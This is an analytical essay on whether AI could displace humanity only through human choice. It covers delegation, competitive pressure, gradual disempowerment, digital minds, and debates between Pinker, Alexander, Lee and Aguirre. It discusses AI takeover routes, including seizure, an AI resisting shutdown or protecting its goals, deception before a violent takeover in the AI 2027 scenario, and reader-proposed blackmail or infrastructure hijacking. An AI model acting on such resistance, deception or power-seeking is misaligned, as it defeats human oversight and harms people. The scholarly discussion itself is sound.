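# Would AI displace humanity only if people chose it? Delegation, competition and digital descendants

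## What takeover, delegation and choice mean in this debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do work and make decisions that people used to handle. Some researchers think this process could end in displacement, meaning that humans would no longer lead the economy or politics, or would be outnumbered. They disagree about how much that outcome would depend on human decisions. The choice view is that AI will displace humanity only if people decide to build it and give it power. Its critics answer that competition between firms or states, or between humans and minds that run on computers, could have the same result even if nobody chose it.

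Suppose a company that makes water pumps employs a dozen buyers, who choose suppliers, haggle over prices and order steel, bearings and motors. The company tries an AI system that can do the same work. At first the system drafts orders and a buyer approves each one. A year later it places orders below a spending limit by itself, and later it negotiates whole contracts, mostly with the suppliers' own AI systems. The buyers retire or move to other jobs, and the company hires nobody in their place. Its competitors do the same at about the same time.

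Each step is an act of delegation, in which a person or institution lets an AI system make a decision or do a task that a human would otherwise have handled. Whether the company has lost power by delegating depends on what "power" means.

### Power to and power over

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two senses of "power" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and money, factories and good engineers all add to it. "Power over" is the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done.

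One party can gain "power to" without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain years to pursue their own plans. "Power over" is always held over someone, but even that person may be no worse off. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions with the team's consent. The coach has power over the players but has not disempowered them. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others.

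This distinction matters because of a short, plausible argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. Bales shows that the argument uses "power" in two senses. People usually expect AI systems to gain power because money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, so systems that pursue goals will tend to acquire them. That is a reason to expect AI systems to gain "power to", the ability to do things. The premise that one party's gain is another's loss holds for domination, but not for this ability. When the pump maker's purchasing system finds cheaper steel, both the system and the company can do more than before.

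An argument that humans would lose needs further facts about the world, including how broad an AI system's goals are and whether it has reason to use force. A system that only has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute has little use for a continent's resources, while one built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might take resources that people need. A system has a reason to control people if it benefits from their labour or if they could obstruct its plans, but Bales thinks this reason applies only across a middle range of ability. Weak systems could not control people, and very strong ones would gain little from human labour and lose little from human resistance. Even in the middle range, trade might take less effort than force, because people fight back.

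Humans could also lose out in different ways. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for a civilisation in which humans have no say.

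Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly readily from the assumptions of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers long concerned with AI takeover, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative. His doubts apply to AI systems that actively seek power. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together cause the same disempowerment. The pump industry is an example of this possibility, so his doubts do not settle that case.

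Humans can lose control even when no AI system gains any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If the purchasing systems of twenty pump makers react to one another's orders and together cause a shortage of bearings, the companies lose some control over production, but no machine gains it. Control in this sense is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a board may not know why its company buys from one foundry rather than another, but still decide whether the company makes pumps.

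### Four routes to displacement

A takeover has happened when AI systems hold so much power over the world that humans can no longer direct its course. Bales uses the word only where AI systems seize that power. The wider sense is more useful for asking about choice, since people can also give power away or let it pass to AI systems without deciding to. Displacement is broader still, because humans could become a minority and keep control over final decisions.

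| Route | How humans lose their place | What people do along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | AI systems take power against human wishes | Build the systems and give them access |
| Deliberate handover | People transfer governing authority to AI systems on purpose | Decide on the transfer itself |
| Competitive delegation | Firms and states delegate task after task to keep up with rivals | Make many separate decisions, each about one organisation |
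| Outnumbering | Minds that run on computers multiply until they hold most jobs, resources or votes | Create the first ones and allow copying |

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the International AI Safety Report distinguishes seizure from competitive delegation, using the terms active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems get round human oversight or oppose it. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The paper assesses experiments that bear on the active kind and leaves out the passive kind, so its findings about deception or self-replication in AI models are not evidence either way about a pump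 maker's purchasing.

Other work merges the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, uses a single category for humans delegating key decisions and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. An expert who rates that category as grave could have either in mind.

One route can also lead to another. One of the claims Bales lists in support of the case for radical disempowerment by seizure is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. A purchasing system that already controls contracts and payments is in a better position to seize further power than one that only drafts orders for approval. Sometimes handover and competitive delegation differ only in motive. A government might put an AI system in charge of its budget because it judges the system wiser, which is handover, or because a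 rival state now plans ten times faster, which is competitive delegation. When such delegation removes human influence through many small replacements, without any seizure, writers call it gradual disempowerment.

### Five senses of "people chose it"

In twenty years, AI systems might do the buying at every company in the pump industry. If the buyer's trade had died out and several boards disliked the arrangement, could we say that people chose it?

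In the weakest sense, people chose an outcome if some human act was necessary for it. If no manager had ever signed a contract for a purchasing system, for example, the buyers would still have their jobs. This sense also covers seizure, because somebody had to build the system that later seized power. If the choice view means no more than this, it is close to trivially true. This sense also blurs the difference between what companies do together and what each can do alone. The outcome required the industry to adopt the systems, yet no single company could have prevented it by refusing.

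A more demanding sense requires every step to have been voluntary. The pump makers meet this requirement too, since each board considered an offer it was free to decline and accepted it. A board that expected to lose its customers to cheaper rivals within two years had a poor alternative, so its case is open to dispute, but most people would still call its acceptance voluntary.

It is much harder to find a moment when people chose the result together. Each board decided only for its own company. No industry body or parliament considered whether pump makers should stop employing buyers, and a vote on it might well have failed. The boards faced a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting a certain way, though all would be better off if none did. Dung relies on the same structure at a far larger scale in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, where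 one premise is that incentives and coordination problems will lead people to build AI capable of disempowering humanity if they can. If the premise holds, a series of voluntary acts could lead to such AI without humanity having decided to build it.

People can agree to a change without understanding its consequences. The boards understood the system's price, error rate and first-year savings, but they did not foresee that the trade would vanish or that suppliers would redesign their sales around machine customers. A unanimous vote of the whole industry would have had the same defect if the voters had known only what the boards knew.

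The remaining sense concerns whether people could still reverse the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because humans may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The boards have kept their legal rights, and any of them can cancel its contract tomorrow. But nobody under forty has ever negotiated for steel, and a single company that went back to human buyers would lose its customers before it had trained the buyers, so the boards can no longer reverse the arrangement. A parliament with money and several years could perhaps still rebuild the trade. If similar delegation had hollowed out parliaments, banks and armies as well, no outside body would remain to do the rebuilding. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term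 "permanent disempowerment" for the loss of every realistic means of restoration, and they note that people might live through it in material comfort.

So the pump industry's outcome needed human acts and came about by voluntary steps, but the people involved did not choose it together, did not understand it and cannot undo it. Other cases combine the senses of choice differently. For example, if a country voted, after long and honest debate, to give an AI system permanent authority over its government, its people would have chosen this together and with full understanding, but could not undo it.

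### Digital minds and uploads

Digital minds are the new kind of population that might outnumber humans. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer. Engineers might build one as an AI, with little or no resemblance to human psychology, or they might scan a particular human brain and run a working model of it. Such a model is called an upload, or em, and the procedure is called whole brain emulation. People who regard either kind of mind as humanity's heirs call them digital descendants.

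Some authors reserve "digital mind" for a mind that has experiences. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids that question and uses traits an observer can check: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to learn, general intelligence and the ability to act in an open-ended environment, for example. A system needs several of these traits but not all. In late 2025, Shiller considered digital minds still largely hypothetical. One AI model on one cluster of chips might serve as a hundred people's virtual friends, and Shiller's method would count a hundred minds even though there is only one model. Any claim that digital minds outnumber humans therefore depends on how they are counted.

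An upload has to be more than a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just as the diarist did, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

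To make an emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain, preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them to trace the connections between neurons. They would then tune a computer model until it matched the recordings. Researchers already have full wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but recording is less advanced. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no method that could capture the individual signals of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself, though the model cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by a co-author of the emulation report, says a human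 brain could plausibly run on a computer within a few decades, but not within a few years. Digital minds built as AI do not depend on these advances in brain emulation.

Arguments that digital minds would crowd out humans rest on cheap copying, adjustable speed and editability. Copying is the most certain of these, because software is routinely copied exactly, and nobody has to understand how a digital mind works to copy it. A human takes nine months to gestate and usually another two or three decades to become a productive worker, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. A copy of a digital mind needs only a computer to run on, and it starts with all the original's skills. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that an owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware.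 They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.

A digital mind's speed would depend on its hardware. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At first, doubling a mind's speed would take about twice the hardware, so a fixed budget could buy either one mind at double speed or two at normal speed. Both options yield two years of thinking per calendar year, but the single fast mind does better on tasks where each step depends on the one before. Sotala calculates that even a 10 percent speed advantage amounts to more than an extra month each year. Owners could also slow minds down to save money. Cold Takes' *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* describes temporary copies that finish a task and then retire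 to a pleasant virtual life at a slow, cheap pace.

But more computing power does not always mean more speed. Much of the growth in computing has come from running more processors side by side. By Amdahl's law, n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If that share is 95 percent, a thousand processors run the program slightly less than 20 times as fast as one.

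Editability is the least certain property. Engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand and change, but they would struggle to edit an upload if neuroscience could not yet explain the brain it came from. Sotala describes a workaround, which is to make thousands of copies, alter each one slightly, test them all at length and delete those that are no better. An owner could also save a copy of a worker who is rested and motivated, and return to it whenever the current one tires. For minds built from scratch, Shulman and Bostrom consider designed preferences that could be as easy to satisfy as a wish for a particular red button to be pressed once. Several of the advantages Sotala lists, including perfect cooperation between copies, the transfer of skills from one mind to another and freedom from human biases, would shrink if minds proved hard to understand and modify, though copying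 would still need only enough hardware.

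## The view that AI displaces humanity only if people let it

Nobody can copy a digital mind until someone has built the first one, and every copy needs a computer that somebody owns and supplies with electricity. The choice view starts from facts like these. Its defenders usually argue for one part of it at a time, but together their claims make the following argument:

1. AI systems do not exist until people build them.
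2. Intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to dominate.
3. An AI system could displace humans only with authority, money and access to the physical world, and it gets these only if people grant them.
4. People can withhold these things, or take them back.
5. So AI will displace humanity only if people decide to build it and give it power.

Under premises 1 and 3, displacement requires human acts. Premise 2 supports premise 3, since a system that doesn't want power has less reason to take what nobody has granted it. Premise 4 matters because we would not normally say that people decided something they could not have refused.

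### Reassurance and refusal

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has long defended premise 2. In a passage that ArtsJournal reposted as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he argues that takeover scenarios rest on the fallacy that intelligence implies "a will to power", when the two traits just happen to occur together in humans. He adds that a system that pursued a single goal and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and empower it.

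In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". According to a summary of the letter by the Chinese news site IT之家, he does worry about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents, and wants to address these dangers with careful safety engineering, independent oversight, liability and human control.

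The journalist Timothy B. Lee defends premises 3 and 4. In his newsletter, Understanding AI, he grants that intelligence would help anyone trying to take over the world, but he argues that controlling the world also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He therefore thinks it is more important to keep AI systems away from weapons and key infrastructure than to try to ensure that nobody ever creates a hostile AI.

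The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from the history of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to treating AI as something like a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet. They also distinguish capability from power. A model may be capable of running an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until a utility connects it, and safeguards can keep capability from becoming power. The word "normal" has misled some readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

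A newer statement of their position gives more weight to AI's potential. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They contrast this with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost everything) will transform society by itself and overcome such bottlenecks. They regard alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, as one defence among several, and want society's resilience to become the central one.

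These writers all use some part of the choice view to argue that takeover is less likely than many fear. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead uses premise 1 to argue that humanity should not build superhuman AI. Because it does not exist yet, he argues, humanity can still "decide not to build our replacement".

Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to any system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which may be extremely capable but lacks that combination. Authorities would measure the computing power used to train and run AI systems and put hard caps on both uses, partly through security features in the chips themselves. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would face strict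 liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. The law would shield makers of more limited systems from that liability, and safety requirements would rise with risk. Aguirre thinks all this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

He does not accept premise 3. He writes of superhuman AI that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, takes a similar view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

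The two camps disagree about when the human decision comes. Lee thinks people can build very capable AI and decide afterwards how much power it gets, while Aguirre thinks the last dependable decision comes before anyone builds it.

### Who builds the later systems?

Premise 1 is hard to deny for the first generation of any kind of AI, but it is less clearly true for later generations. Aguirre observes that AI contributes more and more to its own improvement, and he expects rapid, perhaps runaway progress once AI systems are as good at AI research as human researchers. If each system designs and trains the next, people may have decided to start the process without deciding to build the later systems.

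A defender can reply that training takes chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, so whoever supplies them can still stop. That seems right, as long as the suppliers know what their computers are doing and have not delegated the supplying as well. Narayanan (2026) makes a related allowance in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, where he calls his own framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but does not believe that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

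### Seeking power without wanting it

In the first argument of his letter, Pinker describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He accuses people who fear AI of treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine.

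Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation improves on the last, he argues, AI will at some point pass humans, even at the things it does comparatively badly. He cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single general factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on a given benchmark. He also recalls that in 2022, when models could not add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 did the sum without trouble. Alexander mocks the idea that intelligence has too many dimensions to compare by citing a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions too, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

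Alexander has the stronger argument here, but the exchange is about ability, and a system could outperform people in every field without having any interest in ruling them. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment also still holds, because even a brilliant chemist needs somebody to provide a laboratory.

Premise 2 is harder to reconcile with the expectation, which Bales examined, that systems with goals will tend to acquire resources. Writers call this instrumental convergence. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, lists staying switched on and protecting the goal from alteration as other aims such systems would share. Pursuing these aims requires competence directed at a goal, but no desire for domination. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complains that Pinker has argued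 about AI for years without showing that he knows the idea. Pinker had mocked a different claim, that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

There are good replies. Bales, as the previous section described, argues that a system with a narrow task and a short deadline has little use for power. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, contends that writers define the concept too loosely for it to predict much, and that its best reading describes the behaviour of AI systems poorly. Pinker complained more broadly, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that arguments for existential risk from AI are chains of abstract reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another" and ignore what biology, psychology and the history of technology have found. Some expect people to breed docility into AI as they did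 into dogs, though that depends on what competition rewards.

A reader of Lee's article offered another defence: a language model no more has a goal than Google Maps wants to reach a destination. The user has the goal, and the software lists the steps. But the same reader also imagined software that takes a user's goal, divides it into smaller ones and carries them out, and companies have since worked hard to build such agents. Pinker himself now lists unconstrained agents among the real dangers.

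Premise 2 is probably true as stated, since we can easily describe something very intelligent that wants nothing. But it supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because a system might gather power just to carry out whatever task people gave it. The choice view also depends on the claim that the systems people actually build will not do this, or will do it only in ways people can easily stop.

In his remark about what a sophisticated society would "invent and empower", Pinker was also making a prediction about human prudence. He has since given a reason to doubt that prediction by admitting, according to IT之家, that he did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products.

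### Power that nobody knowingly grants

In the discussion below his article, Lee tests premise 3 by imagining a rogue AI that has a trillion dollars and the online equivalent of a million workers, and sets out to build an army strong enough to overpower civilisation. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Hidden workshops around the world could produce small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee concludes that people would notice and stop any such project long before it became a global threat.

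Several readers thought an AI system could take control without an army. One noted that anybody can earn money from remote jobs and then hire people in cities they will never visit, and asked what would happen if an AI system blackmailed someone into acting for it. Another suggested that a rogue AI could infect an Amazon warehouse, where staff already pack whatever the machines direct them to, or infect a Google Maps data centre and use it to jam roads and keep voters from polling places. Someone replied that these were good examples but asked how anyone would get from traffic jams and toy drones to control of the world.

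People do act in all these cases, but they do not grant an AI system power in any ordinary sense. A mechanic who assembles drones for an anonymous client does not know whether the client is a person or an AI system. AI agents have also occasionally gained access to computer systems without permission. Premise 3 therefore needs qualifying, because an AI system can get some power by theft or deception. Lee argues that it could not get enough this way before people caught it.

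That argument works best for a system that starts from nothing. It works less well once companies and armies have put AI systems in charge of factories that already have permits, because the orders for steel and motors would look routine. One of Lee's readers illustrated this with Neal Asher's science fiction, in which AIs that nations and corporations had long used in their conflicts slowly take over the communication networks and weapons. Lee replied that they agreed. He said people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them, so they should not put it in charge.

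The same pattern appears in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker's second reply to Alexander, opens with the forecast's most violent passage, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Before the attack, the AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, and it brings them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In this scenario, people come to trust the AI before it uses any force. Pinker finds such stories far-fetched, and he may be right.

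*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the two men's letters, describes their difference similarly. In its telling, Pinker regards the machines' reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance, while Alexander expects people to hand the power over. If that is fair, much of their disagreement about premise 3 is really about premise 4.

### Withholding power and taking it back

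People can keep an AI system away from a missile launcher or a bank account, but critics doubt that they will keep doing so when it is expensive. Lee concedes that people may collectively lack the foresight and discipline to do so. One of his readers compared his proposal to telling someone worried about the risks of driving to avoid cars altogether, and argued that solving alignment would cost the economy much less than keeping AI out of the physical world.

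Enforcement is also difficult. In the same discussion, one reader suggested banning robots with enough dexterity to maintain power lines and servers, so that computers would still need people. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator, who could control up to ten robots. The first replied that a minority would always have strong economic reasons to break the rule, so the majority must be able to detect violations. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether a robot has human-level dexterity, but not whether someone is controlling it wirelessly. Rules that do less economic harm may therefore be easier to evade.

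In *Being Against Handoverism*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some people who build AI would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* is skeptical of such claims and describes the idea that technical advance is practically a law of nature as a story that suits the industry. Both could be right, since the companies may be able to halt the industry together even if no single company can. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has urged the whole industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and rejected a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

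Aguirre's caps on computing power would address the concern of Teslo's acquaintances. If a legal limit applied to every company, none would have to stop alone, provided that states could agree on the limit and check one another's compliance. The caps would be less help to an organisation that had already delegated most of its work. The pump makers in the previous section, for example, still had the legal right to cancel their contracts but could no longer afford to.

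Later evidence could strengthen or weaken each of the four premises. Even premise 1, which looks like a truism, becomes an empirical claim once it covers successors that AI systems help design.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build AI | People still decide on each new system and know what it is for | AI systems train successors that no person chose to build |
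| 2. Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | Very capable agents finish long tasks and leave alone what they do not need | Agents gather resources or resist shutdown during ordinary tasks |
| 3. People must grant power | People catch unauthorised actions while they are still small | AI systems gain money or access by deception and keep it |
| 4. People can withhold power or take it back | Organisations take work back from AI systems and survive, or states enforce a limit | Organisations want to take work back but would fail if they did |

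### A necessary act and a collective decision

If the evidence supported all four premises, they would show that someone decides on each step towards displacement, but not that people make one decision covering all the steps. In logical notation, where d is a decision and s is a step, ∀s ∃d (d authorises s) does not imply ∃d ∀s (d authorises s). In the pump industry, someone authorised each step, but no single decision authorised them all.

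In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website, OpenAI employee Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its manufacturing. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happened throughout the global economy, Ball argues, market competition would drive humans to give up their leading place in commerce. He warns more generally that people could make wise decisions at every step and still dislike the overall result.

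Defenders of the choice view can answer that people also act through governments, which exist partly to deal with results that nobody wanted. If voters and legislators could stop the process and do not, their inaction is a kind of choice. Aguirre says something close to this when he calls the present race humanity's "implicit choice", and he lists nuclear weapons, eugenics and the bioengineering of humans as cases where societies have set limits. Yet he evidently does not think an implicit choice is good enough, since he wants humanity to make any decision to build more sovereign AI "deliberately", "not by default in a race".

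This reply preserves a weaker version of the choice view, on which AI will displace humanity only if people fail to prevent it while they still can. That version is easier to defend, and it is enough for Aguirre's purposes because it implies that there is something to prevent and limited time to prevent it. But it offers much less reassurance. To conclude that displacement is unlikely, a sceptic must also show that firms and states, each deciding for itself and watching its rivals, will not build such systems and put them in charge. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe help somewhat, because slow change gives institutions time to notice where they are heading. But competition could still lead a company to replace its staff with AI systems, even if the process took fifteen years.

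## The view that separate choices add up to an outcome nobody chose

Competition is one reason why people might keep giving decisions to AI systems. A simpler reason is that the systems may decide better. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out what could follow in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), where "x-risk" means a risk of existential catastrophe. They start with cars. Human driving may soon become a disadvantage and then a rarity, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. In paraphrase, their argument runs:

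1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. So people will give them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will also be able to make decisions that nobody gave them, because better judgement lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans lose control of the future, it will be bad by human standards.

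AI Impacts counts a system as "better" partly for being cheap and fast, so a company could still prefer a purchasing system that chose slightly worse steel than an experienced buyer if the system cost a hundredth as much.

Premise 2 leaves some decisions with people. Many of us would want a jury of citizens even if a machine reached the right verdict more often, because we care who judges us, but a pump company's customers don't care whether a person or a machine bought its steel. Premise 3 involves something close to seizure, but the argument doesn't need it, since people could give away most decisions themselves. Premise 5 is a claim about values, and people who would welcome digital descendants may reject it.

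The most doubtful step is the one in premise 4, from making decisions to having control. AI Impacts itself gives the main objection, which is that people already own software that is far superior to them and makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes, yet they don't seem to have lost power. A driver who follows a navigation app at every turn has still chosen the destination. A prime minister who delegates ninety-nine decisions in a hundred may still run the country if the remaining one is whom to dismiss. The number of decisions people delegate therefore matters less than whether they can tell how well the systems are serving them and replace those that serve them badly.

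People might not be able to tell which AI systems would serve their interests. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child must hire someone to run it, and many adults apply. Interviews, work trials and references won't reliably show which applicants care about the child's interests and which only appear to. The child has the legal right to hire and fire but doesn't know enough to use it well.

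### Agents who know more than their principals

In *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama writes that he used to have trouble understanding why people couldn't simply switch off a machine that got out of control. He changed his mind after considering how delegation works in human organisations, a subject he has long studied.

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. Agents may serve their own interests, and principals can't watch everything they do. But Fukuyama stresses that agents often have knowledge and skills that their principals lack. A police officer on the street knows more than the chief about what is happening there, and the best armies give junior officers a lot of authority for the same reason. An organisation that wants to react quickly has to give up some control.

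Organisations control human subordinates through rules, reviews of their past actions, and decisions about whom to appoint and remove. Fukuyama thinks rules and reviews can also work for AI agents. A company can restrict a system to narrow tasks, and reprogram or retire it after a bad mistake. He is less hopeful about appointment, which he considers the most effective check on people because it lets an employer choose someone with trustworthy judgement. AI systems learn their abilities rather than being deliberately programmed with them, so an employer may not know what kind of judgement it is getting.

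Fukuyama's example of excessive delegation is Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks. It gave too much authority to a young trader, Nick Leeson, whose bets bankrupted it in 1995. Most financial institutions then tightened their controls. Fukuyama asks whether people could recover from a similar mistake with an AI agent, and says that we can't know in advance. The Barings case is reassuring up to a point, since only one bank failed and the others learned from it. But they survived to do so because Leeson didn't trade for them too. If twenty banks ran copies of the same AI trader, they might all make the same bet at the same time.

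Rivalry makes caution harder. The United States has committed to keeping a human in the loop before a machine uses lethal force, but Fukuyama sees that restriction eroding. Ukrainian and Russian drones can identify and destroy targets without explicit permission, in some cases because their operators have lost contact with them. He also imagines a conflict in which China finds a way to shut down America's most powerful AI systems, and asks whether the United States would forbid its systems to protect themselves, even if the protection would later stop Americans from switching them off. He expects competition between Western companies to create similar temptations.

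Fukuyama calls growing delegation to autonomous machines virtually inevitable, but his theory supports only the weaker claim that organisations face a trade-off between delegation and control. After Barings collapsed, banks moved back towards control. To expect delegation to keep growing, we need a reason why organisations that pull back would lose to those that don't.

### The silent consensus

Dean Ball's automated company, described in the previous section, supplies such a reason because it outperforms even rivals whose staff use AI. In the version of *The Silent Consensus* published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he stresses that humans could lose power without the AI systems rebelling or the owners wanting it to happen. Even extraordinary progress on AI safety might not help, because the systems could be doing exactly what their owners asked. Over time, he suggests, the market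 might serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more.

The "silent consensus" in Ball's title is a belief he finds common in the technology industry, that humans will inevitably lose their primacy in the world, or that no robust alternative is easy to imagine. Someone can share this belief and still hate the prospect. Ball fiercely rejects it. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, his remedies include agreements between industry and government to stop making the kinds of AI system most likely to cause the problem.

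Ball considers the objection that humans don't control the world today either, since there is no "we" that decides what happens. He grants that nobody steers the world from the top, but replies that no other species seriously competes with humans for control of its resources. His reply helps clarify what would be new if AI displaced humanity. Much of history is already the unplanned result of separate decisions, but people would no longer make most of those decisions.

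Some prominent researchers at AI companies, including Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, have said they want humans to stay in control. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle. He wrote that for decades, siding with the machine future has been the best predictor of an organisation's success, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever they originally wanted. This is an insider's impression, and people at a successful AI company may overestimate how general their experience is. But the pressure he describes is the same one that Ball's company faces, here acting on the people who build the systems.

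### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most detailed version of the argument. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system, whether a society or an AI, satisfies what humans want. They consider present economies, states and cultures fairly well aligned, though far from perfectly. People keep them aligned partly through explicit acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think people's implicit influence matters more, which comes from the fact that these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. We easily overlook this influence because we have never seen a society without it.

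The paper's economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they earn money from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, most people would no longer earn money from wages, and without large-scale redistribution, businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

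Companies have incentives besides competition to replace people with AI. Investors may prefer businesses that can expand by copying software. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, while few such rules apply to AI systems. Expecting automation can also lead to it. If students believe that purchasing has no future, they won't train as buyers, and a pump maker that wanted to keep human buyers would struggle to find any.

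States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces with people, who may refuse an order or let the government fall. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, come closest to an exception because they can care less about what their citizens think. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines might resemble one. This pattern is only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

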